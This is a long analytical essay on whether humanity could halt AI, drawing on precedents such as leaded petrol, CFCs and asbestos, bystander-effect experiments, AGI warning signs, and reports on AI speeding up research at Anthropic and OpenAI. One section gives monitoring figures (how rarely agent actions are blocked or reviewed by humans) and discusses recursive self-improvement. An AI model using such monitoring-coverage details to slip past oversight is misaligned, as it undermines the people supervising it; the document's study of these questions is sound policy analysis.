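Leaded petrol shows that people can remove a technology from almost every country, and how long this can take. General Motors adopted tetraethyl lead in the early 1920s to stop engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* how a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect on busy streets. Within a few years, about a dozen workers who made the additive had died. New York State banned sales, and after a one-day federal conference in May 1925, the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended them everywhere.

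Sales of leaded petrol stopped while it was still new. A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. Its members warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and asked for the research to continue, but the Public Health Service never did that research. Sales resumed, and for the next forty years the industry conducted and paid for the studies.

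Lead accumulates in the body, so seven months was too short for the committee to learn what it needed to know. A pause for testing protects people only if the tests last long enough for the harm to appear. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens". By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead, according to the UN Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

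The delay occurred even though an alternative to lead existed. In 1921 General Motors chemist Thomas Midgley drove a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised how cleanly it burned. But alcohol was expensive, and the company expected to profit much more from lead. After it invested in lead, Midgley and his superior denied that any alternative existed.

American drivers first turned away from leaded gasoline because it ruined catalytic converters, not because of evidence that it was poisonous. New cars needed the converters from 1975 to reduce other pollutants, according to Mielke (2018) in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. The US Environmental Protection Agency had proposed a limit on lead on health grounds in 1972, but the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public, according to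 *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The change might have taken even longer if the government had waited for the harm alone to persuade people.

Most rich countries had banned leaded petrol by the 1980s, according to UNEP, but 117 countries still used it in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop selling it, in July 2021. Lead additive makers resisted until late in the process. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a study of New Zealand, describes how one of them, Octel, ran newspaper advertisements that linked unleaded petrol to cancer. In late 1994 New Zealand's energy minister began to waver.

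The ban also did not undo the damage. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, estimate that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half of the world's people had enough lead in their blood to require action by today's standards. Lead from past petrol use, stirred up from the soil, still makes up roughly 30% to 40% of the lead in London's air.

Governments acted much faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It at first required them only to halve their use of CFCs, but they later tightened it into a full phase-out.

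The Protocol also dealt with competition. Its members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily profit by refusing to join. From 1990, rich members paid poorer ones to switch away from CFCs. This is good evidence against Vinge's claim, because governments changed what each country stood to gain and did not have to rely on goodwill. It helped that a few large firms, such as DuPont, made most of the CFCs and could sell the replacements.

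The long delay between asbestos exposure and disease protected the industry for most of a century. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the warnings back to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane described the injuries that asbestos dust caused. By 1918, American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931 but had prosecuted only two offenders by 1968. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, appears on average about 40 years after first exposure. Officials could always say that conditions had improved since the sick workers were exposed, and nobody could prove them wrong for decades.

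Late action on asbestos would still have helped a great deal. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. That is nearly two thirds, even though 1965 was 67 years after Deane's warning. Each year without new exposure prevents some deaths, so there is no single date after which action on asbestos is useless.

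Fossil fuels are the main example of a technology that has so far been too entrenched to stop. *Efficacy of AI activism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts their share of the world's energy at 84%. The largest private oil companies account for only about 15% of production, so governments cannot end oil production by dealing with a few firms, as they did with CFCs. Drivers could give up leaded petrol by putting slightly different fuel in the same cars, but giving up oil requires different cars and changes to power stations and factories. Solar and wind power now make the transition much cheaper, but it is far from complete more than sixty years after the 1965 warning.

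### Technologies that people declined to pursue

Grace argues that there are many cases besides these six well-known ones, and that people who dismiss an AI slowdown as unheard of have overlooked them. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and much medical research. For example, from the 1970s to the 2000s, the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

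She also doubts that economic forces are as powerful as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. The example shows that people can neglect something valuable, but not that they could deliberately hold back from something they already wanted, as AI companies would have to.

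Grace's research group, AI Impacts, studied cases that come closer to this. It looks for what it calls resisted technological temptations, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
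|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (here, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year | Opposition from climate scientists and activists, even to small experiments |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries | Bans in some countries, costly safety rules in others |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Billions or trillions of dollars during the covid pandemic | Medical ethics boards |

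AI Impacts concludes that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when regulators can enforce them. Regulators have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something useful. A few scientists had great influence over the norm in geoengineering. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years.

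The group acknowledges that the main weakness of these cases is that it is unclear who could have profited. A cooler planet, for example, would benefit nearly everyone, but no company could charge them for it. If nobody in particular stood to gain trillions, stopping these technologies did not require anyone to resist a temptation of that size. AI companies, by contrast, expect to collect much of what AI is worth.

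Restricting the deployment of nuclear power also slowed its development. Reactors were becoming cheaper as companies built more of them, until rules and public opposition slowed construction around 1970. With fewer reactors to learn from, engineers stopped finding ways to make them cheaper. AI Impacts is very unsure whether restricting deployment would also slow AI development, since a company may be able to develop a dangerous system with little deployment.

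Heninger (2023), in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, argues that ordinary regulation can stop progress in one industry for about 50 years without a police state or economic collapse. He thinks governments can prevent an invention much more easily than its spread, because copying a design takes far less skill than creating it. This supports the case for acting before anyone builds a dangerous AI, but it also makes his precedents less reassuring for anyone who plans to wait until afterwards.

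Military technology is a harder test of Vinge's claim, since a country that holds back may lose a war. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which they abandoned. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up in 1968. According to *Efficacy of AI activism*, Swedish leaders thought a small arsenal would cost too much and might draw the country into a war, and the public had turned against the bomb.

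The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson from the same history, that a treaty did not stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Both are partly right, because about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. Biological weapons are a worse precedent, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty against them and then secretly kept developing them. Competition, or fear of it, can therefore defeat an agreement when governments cannot check whether others are complying.

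### The critics

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that for technologies with uses throughout the economy, "proliferation is the default". He points out that the Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out much of the world for centuries, but both eventually gave in. *Efficacy of AI activism* replies that even if every technology spreads in the end, a short pause in AI development might be vital to humanity's survival. This is a fair reply to the claim that restraint is pointless, though it leaves open that restraint may only delay the technology.

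A reader of that essay objected that people had used nuclear weapons, CFCs and fossil fuels before deciding against them, and that it might be too late to do the same with human-level AI. The essay's author agreed that people would have to refuse AI before it was deployed, and thought geoengineering was a closer comparison in that respect. In 2021, Harvard researchers postponed a balloon test in Sweden after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected, even though the test would not have released any particles. But a university is more sensitive to that kind of pressure than a company with billions invested.

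Another reader compared AI to the railways and argued that none of the opponents in these cases had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The reader understated the financial interests involved in at least one case. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, even though an earlier extension of their working lives had been expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit.

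Verfassungsblog's essay says people may underestimate restraint because unbuilt technologies leave few traces and historians tend to assume afterwards that they would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need analysis. Some are doubtful. For example, he suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. He also thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long development period without profitable products.

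### How far the comparison reaches

Withdrawals succeeded when a substitute could do the same job and only a small number of companies made the original product. Where either condition was missing, as with fossil fuels, withdrawal has been much slower. Asbestos suggests that even good substitutes are not enough when manufacturers can keep them off the market and victims fall ill decades later.

By this standard, halting the training of more capable AI looks easier than withdrawing existing AI, because a halt would involve few companies and take nothing away from users. Withdrawal would be more like giving up oil, since many offices and hospitals would have no equally good replacement. The comparison is imperfect, because investors have already spent heavily in expectation of better models and would fight a halt.

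None of these technologies could improve itself or act against its own withdrawal. Any resistance had to come from people and companies, such as Octel, which could buy advertisements to defend leaded petrol. Only the engineered bacteria could copy themselves, and because of that danger the scientists at Asilomar recommended strains that could not survive outside the laboratory. Nobody has an equally dependable way to weaken an AI model that someone has copied.

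The harm from most of these technologies also grew roughly with the amount in use. A country that gave up leaded petrol protected its own children even while 117 others kept selling it. As AI Impacts points out, a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case limiting AI as successfully as nuclear power has been limited would not be enough.

Researchers also chose many of these cases because they already knew that restraint had worked. Even if all 160 of Maas's cases hold up, the success rate would be 80% if there were 200 attempts at restraint, but only 1% if there were 16,000. Nobody has counted the failures, so the cases can show that restraint sometimes works but can't be used to estimate *q*, the chance that late action on AI would succeed.

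These cases do give some idea of how long a response takes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and it was the quickest of the three withdrawals. The simple model of AI progress allowed 24 months for a response, which was too slow in its faster scenarios. People might have acted sooner on CFCs if they had expected a catastrophe within two years. Of the six cases in the table, only the scientists who paused their work on recombinant DNA acted that quickly, and they were stopping their own experiments.

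## Experiments and tests on whether people act on early warnings

Scientists paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 before their experiments had hurt anyone. People who want to wait before restraining AI similarly expect governments and companies to notice a warning, agree that it is serious and act while they still can. Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that they won't, because nothing will ever make it obvious that the time has come. He was writing about researchers who wanted to wait until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, was closer before working to make it safe. His argument applies equally well to putting off a halt.

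### Why AI may never set off an alarm

Yudkowsky pointed out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. Yet people who hesitate over the smoke will leave when the alarm rings. He explained this by common knowledge, which exists when everybody knows something, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Once an alarm rings, nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought people who hesitate over smoke are mostly worried about what the others in the room will think, even though they believe they are unsure whether there is a fire.

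Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs, all open to argument, but no clear alarm. For example, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, some people who had thought this would require something like general intelligence mainly learned that it didn't. A sceptic can say the same after each new success, often correctly. Yudkowsky thought the victories of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, were a more worrying sign because its methods were more general, but he couldn't say how many years' warning they gave.

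He also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Most other people knew less than Wright and Fermi. A breakthrough comes when the best-informed team is ready, so how hard it seems to an average researcher is a poor guide to when it will happen.

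Yudkowsky chose these examples because the experts in them were all wrong in the same direction. Experts also err in the other direction, as he did when he set 2010 as the target for his own AI project. The examples are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AGI is far away, but they don't show that it is close.

At a conference where most of a panel of AI researchers agreed that AGI was a long way off, Yudkowsky asked the panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50% to 60%, and within months one had reached about 70%. Neither prediction had failed when he wrote about the exchange, but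 people who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to say what AI won't do in two years.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's account of why people hesitate is based on a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latane and Darley (1968) asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke, then watched to see who would report it.

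| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students, all unaware of the experiment | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

The result for the groups of three is worse than it looks, because a group counted as reporting the smoke if any one member reported it. If each student had been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). With only eight groups, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is far below 98%.

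The students who stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had been embarrassed, according to passages from the paper that Grace (2021) quotes in a reply to Yudkowsky. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly, and did not seem bothered by it. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. If that is how people miss a danger, a government that failed to act on a warning about AI would probably not feel that it was ignoring one, because its officials would believe an innocent explanation.

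Later studies mostly confirm the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less often when others are present. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes a 1981 review in which people who were alone helped more often in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people who were alone helped, compared with less than 53% of those in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people helped less when others were present, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, a fairly modest effect.

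The effect was weaker when the bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing, so the 10% figure from the smoke experiment is probably a poor guide to real crowds. It was also weaker when the situation was dangerous, and in certain dangerous emergencies it disappeared. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* overstates this finding by treating the 2011 analysis as proof that the effect does not hold in dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues suggest that danger weakens the effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. This probably applies less to AI, because researchers still disagree about whether it is dangerous at all.

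Recordings of real emergencies are more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four of them intervened.

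One or two bystanders can break up a fight even if a dozen others do nothing, but one country cannot stop AI if the others keep developing it.

None of these percentages applies directly to governments. The students were strangers with a few minutes to decide, and watching for danger was nobody's job. A government can employ people to watch for years, but it also faces lobbyists and foreign rivals, which the students did not. The same mechanism could still affect governments, because officials who can't judge a technical danger may look at how other governments are reacting. If every government does this, they can all stay calm without any of them having checked whether the danger is real.

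### When a real alarm rings

Grace accepts that fear of looking foolish keeps people from acting, but she doubts that fire alarms remove that fear. She thinks alarms mostly help by waking people up or alerting them to a fire in another part of the building. In schools and dormitories, they also work because someone in authority requires everyone to leave and the noise is unbearable. None of these effects requires common knowledge that there is a fire.

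People sometimes stay where they are after hearing an alarm. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Grace cites an evacuation expert's explanation that customers who had paid for their meals thought they had time to finish, although they could see the smoke and hear the alarms, but she is unsure how well supported this explanation is. She also describes a filmed test in which people sat through an alarm, waiting for someone to tell them what to do, but left quickly when a fire warden told them to go.

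A controlled experiment supports her doubts. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, set off a fire alarm while participants were comparing pictures on a screen. Some participants were alone, while others had a companion, secretly working for the researchers, who either walked out or glanced at the alarm and carried on. Half were in a real room and half in a virtual copy of it.

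| Companion | Left the real room | Left the virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Ignored the alarm | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Walked out | 23 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

The real room is the better test, because only 20% of participants there thought the alarm was part of the experiment, compared with 68% in the virtual one. Only 12% left the real room when the companion stayed, so the alarm clearly did not stop a single calm companion from influencing people. If alarms worked as Yudkowsky described, this one should have made it acceptable to leave whatever the companion did. The 12% figure is close to the 10% who reported smoke in the company of two passive actors, but the two experiments differ in several ways, so the similarity may be partly chance.

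In the same experiment, nearly everyone left when the companion did, which suggests that seeing someone else act can help. If governments behave at all similarly, one country that visibly restricts AI could do more to get others to act than a clearer warning would.

### How concern spreads without an alarm

Grace argues that most public dangers never had an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, and that people dealt with some of them anyway. Usually a few worried people investigate, some of them risk embarrassment by speaking up, and each person who does makes it easier for the next. The pause in recombinant DNA research grew this way from a handful of scientists, though others opposed them until the end. Grace admits that this process is not obviously good enough for AI, but she thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to present the choice as one between acting now and waiting for a signal that will never come.

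A simple model with invented numbers shows how this process can succeed and how easily it can fail. Suppose ten governments would each restrict AI once enough others had done so. The most worried government would act without any others, the next needs one other to act first, the next needs two, and so on up to nine. The first acts, the second follows, and eventually all ten have restricted AI without any alarm. Now suppose the second government needs two others instead of one. The first still acts, but nobody follows, even though nine of the ten governments are as worried as before. An outside observer could not tell in advance which outcome would occur.

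Grace also questions whether the groups in the smoke experiment made a mistake. Nobody was in danger, so the students who stayed were right. People in a group can compare impressions, and perhaps lone individuals are too easily frightened. This is a fair warning against reading too much into laboratory results, but the students didn't know the smoke was harmless, and some kept filling in the questionnaire while coughing.

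Embarrassment can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, each participant sat alone in a room and heard over an intercom what sounded like another person having a seizure. Those who thought four others were listening were less likely to help than those who thought nobody else was, even though the others could not see what they did. The usual explanation is that each person leaves helping to someone else. Governments could fail to act on AI for the same reason, and common knowledge of the danger would not help if each expected another country to deal with it.

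### What is left of the fire alarm argument

Much of Yudkowsky's essay doesn't depend on the psychology of alarms. His strongest point is that people can take each advance as evidence either that AI is getting more capable or that the task was easier than they thought. He predicted that even in the last years before AGI, sceptics would still point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, and prominent researchers such as LeCun still dismiss the danger.

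The claim about embarrassment has held up less well. Since 2017, heads of AI companies and some of the field's best-known scientists have warned publicly about extinction, so a politician who raises the subject now is less likely to look foolish. This change came gradually and without an alarm, much as Grace would have expected. It has not led to a halt, which suggests that fear of embarrassment was only one of the obstacles.

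Yudkowsky also proposed a "law of continued failure", under which an institution that badly mishandles one warning will probably mishandle the next. This is too strong as a law but reasonable as a rule of thumb for anyone working to a short deadline. The US government did correct its mistake over leaded petrol, but it took about fifty years.

Grace suggests planning for AI warnings the way people plan for fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set off an alarm and what everyone should do when it rings. Being cautious at that stage doesn't make anyone look frightened. For AI, this would mean choosing measurable thresholds, agreeing on the response to each, and giving someone the authority to order it. Inside a company, that could be a person with the power to make colleagues stop work on a project.

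If such an alarm rang too often, people would stop taking it seriously. Grace recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she was hardly worried about fire, although the noise still drove her out. The alarm could also ring too late, because nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and Barnett thinks people may find out only after passing it. Setting the threshold low makes the alarm less likely to ring too late but more likely to ring too often.

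### Etzioni's canaries

Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that nobody had both described an actual alarm for AGI and argued convincingly about how much time it would leave. In 2020 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to describe such alarms by naming several signs that should appear before AI becomes dangerous. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners once took underground because gas would overcome the birds first. They included self-driving cars, AI doctors and AI that formulates its own learning problems. With such a list, people can put off drastic measures until a sign appears, provided that enough time remains afterwards to take them.

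When Etzioni wrote, people decided what a machine-learning system should learn, gathered the examples and defined success. AI can now do much of this work, including proposing experiments and interpreting the results, although people still set the overall goals. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. This canary has therefore at least partly collapsed. It is the most worrying of the three because an AI that can decide what to learn next is already partway to recursive self-improvement, so the warning may leave very little time to act.

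Self-driving cars have also arrived, by one definition. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen. Someone who takes "self-driving" to mean able to drive anywhere a human can would say that the sign has not yet appeared. Regulators have treated these cars as a matter of road safety. In 2023, for example, California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The suspension was a sensible response to a dangerous car, but it was unrelated to superintelligence.

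AI doctors are an even harder warning sign to judge. In tests on difficult written cases, AI systems have made more accurate diagnoses than physicians, yet human doctors remain responsible for nearly all treatment. Much of the remaining delay comes from licensing, liability and the habits of hospitals. An AI doctor in every clinic would mark the adoption transition, which can come years after the capability transition. Anyone who waited for that warning could easily get it after a laboratory had already built a far more capable system.

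It is difficult to find a government action prompted by one of these signs. President Trump's June 2026 order on evaluating AI products before release came two months after Anthropic held back Mythos. If Mythos prompted the order, officials were reacting to its skill at getting past computer security, which is not one of these three canaries and was an immediate danger they already understood. Etzioni's best-known recent project, the non-profit TrueMedia.org, also addressed a present problem by detecting political deepfakes.

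Three signs from one person's list are a very small sample, and the test isn't over. In Etzioni's favour, the signs have begun to appear while people can still switch AI off, as a canary's warning should. But they appeared gradually, so there was no day on which everyone could agree that a canary had collapsed, as Yudkowsky had predicted. And no one with the power to restrict AI had agreed beforehand to do so when one collapsed, whereas miners already had a rule to leave when the bird died.

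## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research inside companies

Anthropic decided in advance how much its AI would have to speed up AI progress before the company treated the speedup as a warning. On November 10, 2026, it told investors that it had reached that threshold. Most of the evidence came from inside the company, so people who were waiting for a dangerous system to be deployed would have missed the warning.

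Internal use has also grown quickly at OpenAI. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers were relying heavily on a model that the public could not yet use, though higher spending does not necessarily mean faster research.

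Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public test scores cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI.

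The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its growth rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Method | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
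| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate is that in one year Anthropic made nearly as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It gave two possible reasons why the result was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

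The finding covers well-specified tasks with clear right answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Mythos and otherwise no acceleration. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Those scores raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change given the width of METR's range.

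METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an earlier speed-up. The best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People can therefore nearly double the pace of progress by finding a better training method, without AI doing much of the research. But METR's baseline period began in March 2024, so almost all of it came after that change, and the recent speed-up is in addition to the earlier one.

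Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement about the cause because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions, but it noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted the details behind that finding, which would be especially useful to a sceptic.

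### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI companies measure how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. It published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

To measure AI's share of research, Anthropic adopted a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels of automation for cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. In between, AI first assists people, then collaborates with them, and then leads the work. In AI-led work, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

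The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Its AI, Claude, investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then judged how automated it was.

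By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People and AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

These figures do not measure how much faster the research went. If AI eliminated 26% of working time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI would have to take over half the work to double the pace this way. The real effect could be larger, since collaboration also saves time, or smaller, if people spend much of the saved time checking Claude's work. Claude's ratings of its own contribution could also be biased, though a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise in six months.

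The figures on oversight are more relevant to whether people could stop AI. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts each week for further checks, and people reviewed roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000. The company therefore already relies on AI to decide which of AI's actions a person should see.

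### How much faster the researchers would have to be

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from using more computing power to train models. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to supply two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

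Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra's simple model gives labour and computing power for experiments equal weight, with the speed of software progress proportional to the square root of their product. To improve software two to three times as fast with the same experiments, a company therefore needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that a company would now need about ten times as much labour, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day in the outside world.

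Other estimates of the speedup needed for a doubling are both lower and higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to be about five times as fast. It puts the figure at around eight under the AI Futures Project's model, and at about 40 under an estimate Anthropic had published.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, close to her figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

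Code output is easier to measure than productivity, but harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

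### Testing AI's judgement about experiments

Writing code faster helps less if a company runs the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose better ones. It gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist attacks. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming, so that the results would reflect the tested model's research judgement rather than its coding skill.

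Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. For each problem, the researchers compared how much computing the model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scored 2.

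The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

The same experiment found no acceleration in the quality of the models' final solutions, measured without regard to how much computing they used. That quality has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. So the models now reach a good answer much sooner, but their best answers are improving at the old pace.

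Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which may make the models look more capable than they are. They also did not test whether AI can decide which problems are worth solving. Still, TasteVal addresses one of the main reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, which is that AI researchers would soon run short of computing power. A company whose AI needs half as long to reach the same result can get more from the chips it already has.

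### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic says it has met a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose terms Zinner (2026) sets out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic meets the threshold if one model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its AI improves twice as fast as it would have without much help from AI. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

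The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. On November 9, the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day it said it had based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Both statements can be true because the first was about only one model.

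A good reason to count expectations is that test scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it is over. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later said this had already happened. A company that waits for proof would repeat the mistake of Wiener's bottle maker, who learned too late that he should have stopped production. But expectations give outsiders less to check, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

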